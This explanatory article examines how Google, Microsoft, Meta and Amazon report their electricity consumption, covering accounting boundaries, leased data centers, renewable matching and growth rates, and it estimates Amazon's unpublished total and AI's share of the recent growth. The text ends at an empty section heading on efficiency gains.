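# Reported electricity consumption of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

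## What does a company's reported electricity figure count?

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are American technology companies that run some of the world's largest data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind online services. Google, owned by Alphabet, runs a search engine, YouTube and a cloud business, which rents computing to other organizations. Microsoft sells software and runs the Azure cloud. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Amazon runs an online store, a delivery network and a cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

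Data centers accounted for 97% of Alphabet's electricity in 2025, according to the schedules attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, and 98% of Meta's in 2024, according to Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025). Amazon's electricity also runs warehouses, shops and chargers for delivery vans. Data centers need so much power because they hold thousands of servers that run day and night. Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. AI adds to the load because the chips that train and run AI models draw far more power than ordinary server processors.

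Companies usually publish their electricity use in megawatt-hours (MWh), but large totals are easier to read in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to one million MWh. Microsoft's site at Boydton, Virginia, used 3.11 TWh in fiscal 2025, according to the company's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average draw of about 355 megawatts (MW). Sustainability reports give the energy a site actually used over a year, while news about new data centers usually gives their capacity, the most power a site can draw at one moment, in megawatts or gigawatts.

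### From the meter to the published total

A company bases its figure on utility bills and meter readings, and estimates consumption where these are missing. Microsoft multiplies a site's power capacity or floor area by a coefficient. Alphabet uses floor area and intensity factors that it derives from its own data. Meta uses data it already has, or published figures for energy per square foot. None of the three publishes what share of its total is estimated. An estimate based on capacity can be too high for a new, half-empty building, which draws much less power than its size suggests. Most of the uncertainty is probably in leased space, because a tenant who never sees the utility bill needs estimates more than an owner does.

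All four companies use a rule called operational control to decide which sites to include. The rule comes from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most large companies follow when they count emissions. Under it, a company counts the energy used at the sites it runs, whether it owns or leases them. Amazon defines control as the authority to introduce and implement operational policies at a site.

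The Protocol also sorts emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers fuel that the company burns itself, scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 covers the emissions of its suppliers and customers. The reported electricity total broadly follows scope 2 and generally excludes electricity whose emissions fall in scope 3. Meta, for example, treats the power that builders use on its construction sites as outside its control and puts the emissions in scope 3.

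The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's figures for fiscal 2025, and Ernst & Young (EY) reviewed Alphabet's for calendar 2025. Both gave limited assurance, meaning they asked questions, ran analytical checks and reported that they knew of no material change the figures needed. Deloitte also compared a selection of the numbers with underlying records. It says its review provides substantially less certainty than a full examination, and warns that other acceptable methods might have produced materially different amounts. Such reviews are better for catching arithmetic errors than for deciding which operations a company should count. Amazon publishes assured figures for its emissions, including 3.74 million tonnes from purchased energy in 2025, but does not publish an electricity total.

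### Energy, fiscal years and revised figures

A company's total energy use includes fuel and purchased heat, steam and cooling as well as electricity. Alphabet used 43.59 TWh of electricity in 2025 and 44.05 TWh of energy in total. For Microsoft, the two figures are 37.03 and 37.46 TWh. Mistaking one figure for the other therefore currently causes an error of only about 1%. Meta publishes its total energy use in gigajoules. Its 2024 total of 67.1 million gigajoules converts to 18.64 TWh, compared with 18.42 TWh of electricity.

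The gap could widen if the companies generate more of their own power, because the fuel a gas plant burns contains considerably more energy than the electricity the plant delivers. Harder (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* that Meta may turn to gas plants where utilities cannot deliver power fast enough.

Differences in reporting periods are a bigger problem. Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July 1 to June 30, so its 2026 report covers the twelve months that ended on June 30, 2025. Only half of that period falls in calendar 2025, the year Alphabet's figure covers. Secondary sources often ignore this difference. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026), for example, gives the figure as Microsoft's use "in 2025". Microsoft's consumption grew by 24% that fiscal year. At that rate it would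 grow by about 11% in six months, which would make Microsoft's figure for calendar 2025 around 41 TWh rather than 37.

Companies also restate earlier years. Microsoft does so after significant changes in its structure, methods or data accuracy, and it adds an acquired company's data starting the year after the purchase closes. Deloitte reviewed each year's figures when they were new but gives no assurance on later revisions, so a growth rate can compare a reviewed figure with one that nobody outside the company has checked. Taking a whole series from the latest report is still safer than combining numbers from several reports, which may use different methods.

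### Leased data centers

Microsoft's fact sheet has a table of electricity use by data center location, which looks at first like a map of the company's computing. It lists 29 locations, from Boydton down to Queretaro in Mexico, and they sum to 15.93 TWh. That is only 43% of Microsoft's electricity, because the table covers only data centers that Microsoft owns. It also lies outside Deloitte's review. Setting it beside Microsoft's regional totals shows how much the owned share varies:

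| Region, fiscal 2025 | All Microsoft electricity (TWh) | Data centers Microsoft owns (TWh) | Owned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 5.49 | 0.70 | 13% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 9.98 | 3.54 | 36% |
| Americas | 21.56 | 11.69 | 54% |
| World | 37.03 | 15.93 | 43% |

The other 21.1 TWh went to leased data centers, offices and labs, testing new data centers before they open, and small owned sites that together make up less than 1% of the owned total. Microsoft does not publish the split. Offices probably used little of it, since Alphabet's offices and other facilities used 1.17 TWh in 2025. If Microsoft's used about as much, close to 20 TWh remains for leased data centers and testing. Leased data centers would then very likely account for around half of all the electricity Microsoft uses. S&P Global describes leasing from wholesale providers as a growing part of the company's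 strategy.

The table is therefore a poor guide to local demand. Its figure for Sydney, 7,704 MWh (an average of less than 1 MW), covers only the buildings Microsoft owns there.

Leasing also raises the question of who counts overhead electricity, which goes to cooling, power conversion and lighting rather than to computing. The usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. S&P Global gives Microsoft's average as 1.17, or 17 units of overhead for every 100 units used for computing. Amazon reports 1.14 for AWS in 2025, and Meta reported 1.08 for 2024. PUE measures how efficient the building is, so a company's PUE can fall while its total electricity consumption rises.

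(A sister measure, water usage effectiveness or WUE, gives liters of water per kilowatt-hour. Meta's was 0.19 in 2024, counting the water it withdrew against the electricity that reached its computers. WUE ignores the water that power plants use to make the electricity. Meta put that at 72,207 million liters for 2024, some 23 times what its own sites consumed.)

In a leased data center, Alphabet counts only the electricity its own computers use, because it controls them. It reports the emissions from the building's overhead under scope 3, where it listed 555,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2025 but did not give the electricity use behind them.

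Alphabet's location-based scope 2 emissions, which are based on the average carbon intensity of local grids without credit for renewable contracts, were 15,148,700 tonnes. Dividing by 43,586,600 MWh of electricity gives 0.348 tonnes per MWh. At that rate, 555,000 tonnes would correspond to roughly 1.6 TWh, which would add just under 4% to Alphabet's reported total.

This assumes that the leased sites sit on the same mix of grids as the rest of the company. The estimate would be 1.1 TWh if they were all in Asia-Pacific, where Alphabet's grids are dirtier, and 3.2 TWh if they were all in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It is also biased upward, because the 555,000 tonnes include emissions from producing the fuel and from losses on power lines, while the 0.348 figure does not. If these add a fifth (an assumed figure), the estimate falls from 1.6 to about 1.3 TWh. A figure between 1 and 2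 TWh seems most likely, which is too little to change any broad comparison between the companies.

Meta used to treat the overhead of leased data centers as Alphabet does, but in 2023 it moved those emissions into scope 2, without applying the change to earlier years. Its reported electricity for leased data centers rose from 1.11 TWh in 2022 to 2.19 TWh in 2023 and 3.07 TWh in 2024, when it was a sixth of the company's total. Some of the 2023 increase may come from the accounting change rather than growth, but it is hard to know how much because Meta's note on the change covers only emissions.

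Microsoft reports nothing under the scope 3 heading for leased assets because, it says, scopes 1 and 2 already include them. Amazon likewise includes AWS data centers in scope 2 if it has operational control of them, whether they are owned, leased or co-located.

### Computing rented from other cloud companies

A company that rents computing in another company's cloud, rather than leasing a building, uses servers that the provider owns and runs. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta give no explicit rule for this case in their methodologies, but the principle of operational control suggests one. Alphabet counts its computers in leased buildings because it controls them, and a cloud customer does not control the provider's servers. The electricity should therefore appear in the provider's total, and the customer should record only the emissions, as a purchased service in scope 3.

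Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that Meta has been signing cloud deals to bring capacity online faster in 2026, according to Computer Weekly. If Meta rents from Google, the electricity probably appears in Google's figure, so a sum over the four companies still includes it. If Meta rents from a provider outside the four, the sum probably leaves that electricity out. In both cases, Meta's own total would understate the electricity used to run its services. The totals for Google, Microsoft and Amazon would overstate the electricity used for their own services, because their data centers also do AI work for cloud customers.

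### What "100% renewable" means

Google's electricity demand rose 37% in a year when it matched 100% of its consumption with renewable purchases, according to Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta's demand rose 35% in 2025, also with a 100% match. The match can stay at 100% while demand grows because it is the ratio of renewable electricity bought to electricity used, so purchases only have to keep up with use.

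Companies match their electricity use with renewable energy over a whole year, so their data centers may still run on other power at any given hour. They do this mostly through long-term contracts with wind and solar farms and through certificates, each of which stands for one MWh of renewable generation. Alphabet's match for 2025 consisted of 32.99 TWh under long-term contracts, 0.02 TWh from its own sites and 10.58 TWh of renewable power that was already in the local grids. Purchases in one region can also make up for a shortfall in another. In Asia-Pacific, Alphabet used 4.49 TWh but could allocate only 0.68 TWh of renewable electricity to that use.

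Market-based scope 2 emissions, which give credit for renewable contracts, can change much more than electricity use. In February 2025, Microsoft stopped buying short-term certificates from existing renewable projects. Its market-based emissions rose about tenfold in fiscal 2025, from 0.26 million tonnes to 2.71 million, while its electricity use grew by 24% and its location-based emissions by 21%. MWh figures are the best guide to physical demand, followed by location-based emissions.

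### Voluntary and required disclosure

The companies publish their worldwide electricity totals voluntarily, so Amazon can leave its own out. Laws in Europe and California require related disclosures, but the resulting figures are not the same as these totals.

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, as revised in 2023, requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing capacity to report their energy use every year to a European database, but the public sees only aggregated results. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which appeared on September 21, may lead to more detail about individual sites. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the scheme faced two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament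 and the Council, and the first labels for individual data centers should appear in 2027. *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until December 14, 2026, and plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027. These measures apply only to sites in Europe, so even if every site's figures were published, they would not add up to a company's worldwide total.

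California's SB 253, as passed in 2023, applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. All four companies qualify. The law requires them to disclose scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027, but not electricity use in MWh. Location-based emissions still allow a rough estimate of a company's electricity use if the grids it draws on are known. Market-based emissions are little help because renewable contracts can bring them close to zero no matter how much electricity the company uses.

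## How much electricity has each company reported, and how fast is it growing?

Google used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025. Microsoft used 37.0 TWh in the twelve months to June 2025, and Meta probably used about 25 TWh in 2025. Amazon published a total of 30.9 TWh for 2021 but no total for 2025, when it probably used more than any of the other three.

| Company and year | Total electricity (TWh) | Growth over the year before | Data centers (TWh) |
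|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fiscal 2020 | 10.77 | – | – |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2021 | 13.62 | 26% | – |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2022 | 18.15 | 33% | – |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2023 | 23.57 | 30% | – |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2024 | 29.83 | 27% | – |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | 37.03 | 24% | 15.93 (owned sites only) |
| Google, 2023 | about 25 | – | – |
| Google, 2024 | 31.8 to 32.1 | 27–28% | 30.7 to 30.8 |
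| Google, 2025 | 43.59 | 37% | 42.42 |
| Meta, 2024 | 18.42 | – | 18.06 |
| Meta, 2025 | about 24.9 (estimate) | 35% | – |
| Amazon, 2021 | 30.88 | – | – |
| Amazon, 2025 | 63 to 74 (estimate) | 20–24% a year since 2021 | – |

Meta's 2025 total is its 2024 total plus the 35% growth that Clancy reported. Amazon's is an estimate from its emissions, calculated below. Google's 2024 figures are ranges because two versions seem to be in use.

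Microsoft has the most consistent figures, since all six years come from its latest fact sheet. Its consumption has risen by a larger amount each year: 2.9 TWh in fiscal 2021, then 4.5, 5.4, 6.3 and 7.2. The percentage growth rate, however, has fallen every year since fiscal 2022, from 33% to 24%. Over the five years, consumption grew by an average of 28% a year, a pace that doubles it in a little under three years. Revenue grew more slowly, so Microsoft's electricity use per million dollars of revenue rose from 75 MWh in fiscal 2020 to 131 MWh in fiscal 2025.

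Google's growth has sped up even in percentage terms. The news site Trellis reports that Google's power consumption has risen 250% since 2019, which implies about 12.5 TWh in 2019. From that level, consumption grew by an average of 19% a year to reach 25 TWh in 2023. It then grew 27 or 28% in 2024 and 37% in 2025. Google added 11.8 TWh in 2025, more than Microsoft's entire consumption in fiscal 2020.

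Meta uses less electricity than Google, but its use is growing almost as fast. If the 35% growth figure is right, Meta added about 6.4 TWh in 2025. Electricity use at its leased data centers had already risen by 40% in 2024.

Google, Microsoft and Meta together used about 105 TWh in their latest reporting years, roughly a third more than the year before. Microsoft's 24% growth figure doesn't cover the second half of 2025, so any faster growth in those months will first appear in its next report.

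### Google's growth in 2025: 37%, 38.4% or 39%?

Google reports that the company's total electricity demand grew 37%. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reports 38.4% growth for data centers only. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* applies a 39% growth rate to the company total in its headline, but this is the data center rate rounded up. The article describes an 11.8 TWh increase in data center use, "almost 39%".

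That leaves a smaller puzzle about the 2024 base. Google's original figures for 2024 were 32.1 TWh for the company and 30.8 TWh for its data centers. Measured against those, growth in 2025 comes out at 36% for the company and just under 38% for data centers, a little below the published rates in both cases. Working backward from the published rates gives slightly lower figures for 2024:

- For the company, 43.59 TWh divided by 1.37 is 31.8 TWh.
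- For data centers, 42.42 TWh divided by 1.384 is 30.65 TWh. Subtracting New Project Media's 11.8 TWh from 42.42 gives almost the same answer.

These two results are also consistent with each other. The difference between them, about 1.15 TWh, would be the electricity used by offices and other facilities in 2024, which is close to the 1.17 TWh they used in 2025. Google most likely restated its 2024 figures downward by 1% or less and calculated all three growth rates from the revised figures. The arithmetic doesn't explain why Google would have made the change, but the effect is too small to matter for most purposes. The rate to use for the company as a whole is 37%.

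Trellis reports that Google's location-based emissions also rose 37% in 2025. They grew at the same rate as its electricity consumption because the grids Google draws on were, on average, about as carbon-intensive in 2025 as in 2024.

### Amazon's missing total

Amazon used to publish its total electricity consumption. Its *2021 Sustainability Report Data Summary* lists 30.88 TWh, more than twice what Microsoft used in fiscal 2021. Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives no total in either its energy chapter or its data tables. Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Reporting Framework Summary*, an index that matches its disclosures to the main reporting standards, has an entry for energy consumption, but it only refers to the same chapter and tables.

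Amazon must know its total electricity use, because it needs that figure to calculate its renewable match. It adds the output of the renewable projects it has backed to the renewable electricity already in the local grids, then divides the sum by the electricity its operations used. Ernst & Young reviewed the 2025 result, which was 100%. Its statement includes the formula but none of the quantities used in it, so outsiders cannot calculate Amazon's total.

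The statement confirms that the missing total covers the whole company, including subsidiaries such as the grocery chain Whole Foods Market, so any estimate for data centers alone should be lower.

### Why 131 TWh is not Amazon's consumption

The only large electricity figure in Amazon's 2025 report is 131,000 gigawatt-hours (131 TWh) of "carbon-free energy production annually". This figure measures supply and appears to include power plants that have yet to be built. It is easy to mistake for consumption, particularly because it appears beside a claim to have matched 100% of consumption with renewables.

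Amazon describes a portfolio of 42 gigawatts that could power 13 million American homes "once fully operational". The average American home uses 10,791 kWh a year, according to a figure Google cites, so 13 million homes would use about 140 TWh. That is close enough to 131 TWh to suggest that both numbers describe the finished portfolio. Amazon's table lists the projects as being at various stages of development and construction.

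The difference is clearer in the 2021 data, because Amazon listed consumption and production separately that year. It consumed 30.88 TWh, and the projects it had announced by then were expected to produce 33.7 TWh a year, or 109% of that. But Amazon reported matching only 85% of its consumption with renewable energy, even counting renewable power already in the grid, so much of the 33.7 TWh was evidently not yet being produced.

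Even the projects' actual output would not be enough to calculate Amazon's consumption, because the renewable match also counts grid power and leaves out nuclear plants, two of which are in the carbon-free portfolio. Amazon's production figures are also not wholly reliable. The 2025 report lists 42 MW of rooftop solar capacity and 454,000 MWh of generation from it, but 42 MW running at full power all year, day and night, would produce only 368,000 MWh.

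TechRadar's headline *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025* is also misleading, because the article compares greenhouse gas emissions, not energy use. It gives 80.9 million tonnes for Amazon and 77.8 million for New Zealand in 2024. About three quarters of Amazon's emissions come from its supply chain and 5% from purchased electricity, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how much electricity it used.

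### An estimate from water use

Amazon does publish how much water its data centers use, along with their ratio of water to electricity use. Dividing the water use by this ratio gives an estimate of the electricity they use.

In 2025 Amazon's leased, owned and shared data centers withdrew 9.4 billion liters of water, or about 2.5 billion gallons. Water usage effectiveness was 0.12 liters per kWh. Dividing 9.4 billion by 0.12 gives 78 billion kWh, or 78 TWh. Both inputs are rounded, so the answer could lie anywhere from 75 to 82 TWh. (Starting from the rounder figure of 2.5 billion gallons gives 79 TWh, with a range of 74 to 84.)

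The 78 TWh excludes overhead, because Amazon defines the ratio as liters withdrawn per kWh "of IT load". Multiplying 78 TWh by the PUE of 1.14 in Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* gives a total of 89 TWh, with a range of about 85 to 94.

The two published numbers used in the calculation seem to cover different sites. The 9.4 billion liters include shared data centers, where Amazon rents space in another operator's building. The ratio of 0.12 covers only sites that AWS owns or leases, and excludes the shared ones, which provided about a fifth of Amazon's computing power in 2024. If shared sites use more water per kWh than the others, the ratio is too low for the combined total and the electricity estimate is too high.

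They may well use more. Amazon says that its data centers withdraw about one-seventh as much water as the average data center, which implies an industry average of about 0.84 liters per kWh. Microsoft's latest ratio is 0.27. Suppose that shared sites account for a fifth of the electricity that reaches Amazon's computers. The average ratio across all sites is then 0.8 × 0.12 plus 0.2 times the ratio at the shared sites, and the estimate changes as follows:

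| Water ratio at shared sites (liters per kWh) | Electricity reaching computers (TWh) | With overhead at 1.14 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12, the same as Amazon's own sites | 78 | 89 |
| 0.27, Microsoft's ratio | 63 | 71 |
| 0.84, the implied industry average | 36 | 41 |

The 89 TWh estimate is of little use by itself because one unknown could cut it by half. It is best read as the top of the plausible range.

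### Checking the estimate against emissions and capacity

Amazon's emissions allow a better estimate of its total electricity use. Ernst & Young's review of the company's greenhouse gas figures puts its location-based emissions from purchased electricity at 21.82 million tonnes for 2025. Dividing that by a reasonable carbon intensity for the grids gives roughly how much electricity Amazon purchased.

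Microsoft's emissions work out to 0.325 tonnes per MWh. Amazon would have used 67 TWh at that intensity, or 63 TWh at Alphabet's 0.348 tonnes per MWh. Microsoft and Alphabet publish both emissions and electricity use, so the method can be tested on them. Applying Microsoft's intensity to Alphabet's emissions gives 46.6 TWh, 7% more than the 43.6 TWh Alphabet reported.

Amazon's mix of grids may be cleaner than either company's, because about 86% of its self-built computing capacity is in the United States, according to S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026). Microsoft's electricity in the Americas produces about 0.295 tonnes per MWh, well below its figure for Asia. If all of Amazon's electricity were that clean, its total would be 74 TWh. The plausible range is therefore roughly 63 to 74 TWh for the whole company, including warehouses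 and shops.

Amazon's data centers alone could have used 89 TWh only if the grids supplying them emitted no more than 0.245 tonnes per MWh, about a sixth less than Microsoft's grids in the Americas. That is possible if Amazon's sites cluster in places with a lot of hydropower or nuclear power, but a rate of 0.245 would leave no emissions for the warehouses.

Amazon's computing capacity also suggests that the 89 TWh estimate is too high. S&P Global counts more than 7.2 gigawatts of self-built computing capacity at Amazon in the first quarter of 2026. Running at full power for a year, that would use 63 TWh, or 72 TWh with overhead. Adding shared sites, at a fifth of the total, brings it to 90 TWh. To use 89 TWh in 2025, nearly every server would have had to run at full power all year, including servers that Amazon had not yet installed for most of the year. Amazon added more than 1.2 gigawatts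 of data center capacity in the fourth quarter alone. This check is rough because S&P Global's figure is a minimum and may leave out buildings that Amazon leases whole, but data centers run well below their rated capacity.

A total of about 70 TWh for all of Amazon fits the evidence better than 79 or 90 TWh for its data centers alone. It also fits the water figures if shared sites use about as much water per kWh as Microsoft does. Even the low end of the emissions-based range, 63 TWh, is well above Google's 43.6 TWh, so Amazon is probably the largest user of the four, although its exact total is uncertain.

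### How fast is Amazon growing?

Emissions also give a rough growth rate for Amazon's electricity use. Amazon's location-based emissions from electricity were 15.67 million tonnes in 2023, so they rose 39% in two years, or 18% a year. Its electricity use probably grew somewhat faster, because grids have become cleaner. Microsoft's emissions per MWh fell by 5% between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, and a similar fall at Amazon would mean its electricity use grew about 21% a year.

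The longer record is consistent with this, since Amazon's consumption would have had to grow 20 to 24% a year to go from 30.88 TWh in 2021 to between 63 and 74 TWh in 2025. That is a slower rate than Google's or Meta's, but Amazon started from a much larger base. Growing 21% to reach 70 TWh would add about 12 TWh in a year, as much as Google added in 2025.

Amazon's own report gives a higher figure, a 34% rise in emissions from purchased electricity in 2025. This is not a reliable measure of growth in electricity use, because market-based emissions also change with Amazon's renewable contracts.

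## How much of the growth is due to AI?

None of the four companies appears to publish how much of its electricity AI uses, so outsiders can only estimate AI's share of the growth. Data centers account for nearly all of the recent growth, and AI is probably the main reason they are growing. Based on the evidence for Google, AI could account for anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the company's growth, and more than half seems most likely.

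The answer depends partly on what counts as AI. Google, Meta and Amazon used machine learning to rank search results, choose advertisements and recommend products long before chatbots became popular. An estimate based on the number of AI chips includes that older work as well as generative AI, which produces text, images and video. A comparison with electricity use before the chatbot boom mostly measures generative AI.

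### What the companies say

In its report on 2024, Google wrote that its "growing electricity needs aren’t solely driven by AI" (quoted in Bioterra, 2025). Google also attributed the growth to Google Cloud's expansion, investment in Search and YouTube's increasing reach. This means that AI didn't cause all of the growth, but it reveals little else about AI's share, because the other causes also involve AI. Cloud customers rent AI chips, and Search now includes AI-written answers.

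A year later, Google's emphasis had shifted to AI. Google called the 37% rise in 2025 the largest load growth in its history and wrote of the energy needed to support "the growing demand for AI". In a passage quoted by ESG Dive, it wrote that its climate impact had grown "alongside the unprecedented growth of AI". S&P Global describes the rise as largely fueled by Google's AI ambitions. None of these statements includes a figure for AI's share of the growth.

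Google's April 2026 paper, *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), attributes the 27% rise in data center electricity use in 2024 to all of Google's products and services, "including AI", and gives no separate figure for AI. The 2025 metrics that Ernst & Young reviewed for Alphabet have a single line for total energy and none for AI.

AI's electricity use is hard to separate out because the same data centers run Search, YouTube, Google Cloud and the Gemini chatbot, according to Google's *Environmental Report 2025* (2025). But Google has measured the energy used by a single Gemini prompt, so it can evidently trace some of its electricity use to AI.

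Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* names AI infrastructure as a driver of demand for energy, water, land and materials, but does not give AI's share of that demand. Microsoft reports its electricity use by region and Meta by type of site, and neither breakdown separates out AI.

Amazon attributes the 34% rise in its emissions from purchased electricity in 2025 to data centers and the electrification of its delivery network and buildings. Electric delivery vans account for very little of the growth in electricity use. Amazon added about 21,300 of them in 2025. If each drives 100 miles a day for 300 days a year and uses 0.5 kWh per mile (assumed figures), the new vans need about 0.3 TWh a year, while Amazon's total electricity use probably grew by around 12 TWh.

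### Google's earlier estimate

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson et al., 2022), a paper by Google researchers, estimated that machine learning used 10 to 15% of Google's energy in 2019, 2020 and 2021, based on one week in April of each year. About three fifths of that energy went to inference, which means running finished models, and two fifths to training new ones.

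The estimate predates the generative AI boom, so it says nothing directly about today's share, but it does provide a starting point. Google's growth between 2019 and 2023 implies that it used about 18 TWh in 2021. If machine learning took 15% of that, everything else took about 15.3 TWh. What AI uses now then depends on how fast everything else has grown:

- At 10% a year, everything else would have used 22.4 TWh in 2025. That leaves about 21 TWh for AI, or half of Google's electricity. AI would account for 72% of the growth since 2021.
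- At 20% a year, everything else would have used 31.7 TWh, leaving about 12 TWh for AI. AI would account for 36% of the growth.

The second case is hard to believe, because Google's total consumption grew by only about 19% a year before the boom. The first is more plausible, but Google publishes nothing that would confirm it.

### Growth before and after ChatGPT

Another approach is to extend the trend from before the AI boom and attribute any growth above it to AI. The boom began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's data center electricity use grew 17% in 2023, 27% in 2024 and about 38% in 2025, which looks like a clear AI effect. Microsoft's growth rate peaked at 33% in fiscal 2022, which ended five months before ChatGPT's release, although its annual increase in TWh kept growing.

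The result depends heavily on whether the old trend is growth by a constant percentage or by a constant number of TWh per year. The table uses 2023 as the base year for Google's data centers and fiscal 2022 for Microsoft.

| | Google data centers, 2023 to 2025 | Microsoft, fiscal 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual growth | 18.2 TWh | 18.9 TWh |
| Excess over constant percentage growth (17% and 33%) | 9.3 TWh | None (about 6 TWh below the trend) |
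| Excess over a constant yearly increase (3.5 and 4.5 TWh) | 11.2 TWh | 5.3 TWh |

For Google, both versions put the excess at between half and two thirds of the growth. For Microsoft, one version gives 28% and the other gives a negative figure. AI probably did add to Microsoft's electricity use, since the company hosted much of OpenAI's computing. A better explanation for the low figures is that a 33% growth rate could not have continued on a larger base, and that AI became the main source of growth as ordinary cloud growth slowed.

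Google's result has the same weakness. Growth in its other services may have slowed or sped up since 2023, and some of that year's growth already came from AI.

Limits on power supply also affect the comparison. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* reports that Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, said grid constraints may slow development in some regions. A company short of power may give new capacity to AI at the expense of other work, in which case AI's electricity use would grow faster than the company total suggests.

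### Counting chips

AI models run mostly on accelerators, chips built to do many calculations at once. One can estimate their annual electricity use by multiplying the number of accelerators by the power each one needs, the average load, the 8,760 hours in a year and the data center's PUE, which adds the overhead.

The research firm Omdia estimated in December 2024 that Microsoft had bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper accelerators that year. These purchases are old, but they suit Microsoft's latest reported year, which began in July 2024. A Hopper chip can draw 700 watts. Nvidia's standard server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip once processors, memory and fans are included. The calculation then runs as follows:

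1. 485,000 chips at 1.28 kilowatts each need about 620 MW.
2. Multiplying by Microsoft's PUE of 1.17 raises this to about 725 MW.
3. Running at that level all year would use 6.3 TWh.
4. At an average load of 70% (an assumed figure), the chips would use 4.4 TWh. At 50%, they would use 3.2 TWh.

Microsoft's electricity use grew by 7.2 TWh that year, so one year's purchases of one family of chips could account for 44 to 62% of the increase. The periods match only loosely, because some of the chips were already running before July 2024 and the count excludes others bought in early 2025.

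The same method gives much less for the other three companies, because they rely more on chips they designed themselves:

| Company | Hopper chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Their electricity at 70% load (TWh a year) | Own-design chips deployed in 2024 (Omdia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 4.4 | 200,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 | 1.9 | 1.5 million |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 1.7 | 1.3 million |
| Google | 169,000 | 1.4 | 1.5 million |

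The chips in the last column vary widely in size, and many draw much less power than a Hopper, so multiplying their number by 1.28 kilowatts would not give a reliable estimate of their power use. But leaving them out would omit most of Google's and Amazon's accelerators.

Google's data centers used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than the year before, which is an average draw of about 1,350 MW, or 1,240 MW after removing overhead. At 70% load, that is enough for roughly 1.4 million additional accelerators with the power needs of an Nvidia Hopper. Google is one of the world's largest buyers and builders of AI chips and could conceivably have added that many, so this estimate can't rule out that AI caused nearly all of its growth in 2025. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips draw 1 kW or more each, so the same growth would take fewer of them.

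### Energy per prompt

The third method starts from how people use AI. Vahdat and colleagues report that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, down from 7.91 watt-hours a year earlier. A television uses about 0.24 watt-hours in nine seconds. The measurement covers the accelerators, the rest of the server, idle machines kept in reserve and data center overhead.

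Google does not appear to publish how many prompts Gemini receives, so this estimate uses ChatGPT's volume, which OpenAI put at about 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. At 0.24 watt-hours each, that many prompts would use 0.22 TWh a year, or 0.5% of Google's electricity in 2025. Median prompts would account for the 11.8 TWh increase only if Google had answered an extra 135 billion of them a day, about 16 for every person on Earth.

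AI may still account for a significant share of Google's electricity use. Multiplying the median energy per prompt by the number of prompts can understate the total, because the median doesn't reflect how much energy the heaviest prompts use. Suppose one prompt in ten needs 50 times the median, perhaps because the user pastes in a long document or the model reasons at length. The average would then be about 1.4 watt-hours, and the yearly total would be about six times as large.

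The method also leaves out most kinds of AI work. It omits model training, image and video generation, and all AI use by cloud customers. It also omits AI features inside other products, which often run without anyone typing a prompt. The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* notes that Google has built Gemini into fifteen products with at least half a billion users each.

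The figure also goes out of date quickly. Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* describes it as a snapshot that will change with new models and the way people use chatbots. At the May 2024 rate of 7.91 watt-hours per prompt, the same 2.5 billion daily prompts would use 7.2 TWh a year instead of 0.22. Per-prompt figures are close to useless for working out AI's share of a company's electricity use, though they help in judging the footprint of one person's chatbot habit.

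### AI for cloud customers

Much of the AI in these data centers belongs to other companies. Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI among the customers running their most demanding AI work on AWS, and Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure. An estimate based on a cloud provider's own AI products leaves out this work, but one based on the number of AI chips the provider owns includes it. Adding a separate estimate of OpenAI's electricity use to the totals for Microsoft and Amazon would count a large part of it twice.

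Cloud providers also grow for reasons unrelated to AI. When a business moves its software from its own servers to AWS, the software's electricity use becomes part of Amazon's total. Amazon cites research that its data centers process data 4.1 times more efficiently than a customer's own. At that ratio, a job that used 4.1 kWh on the customer's premises adds 1 kWh to Amazon's consumption but cuts overall consumption by 3.1 kWh. AWS revenue rose 20% in 2025, but that figure doesn't separate these moves from AI work.

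### Efficiency gains and rising demand

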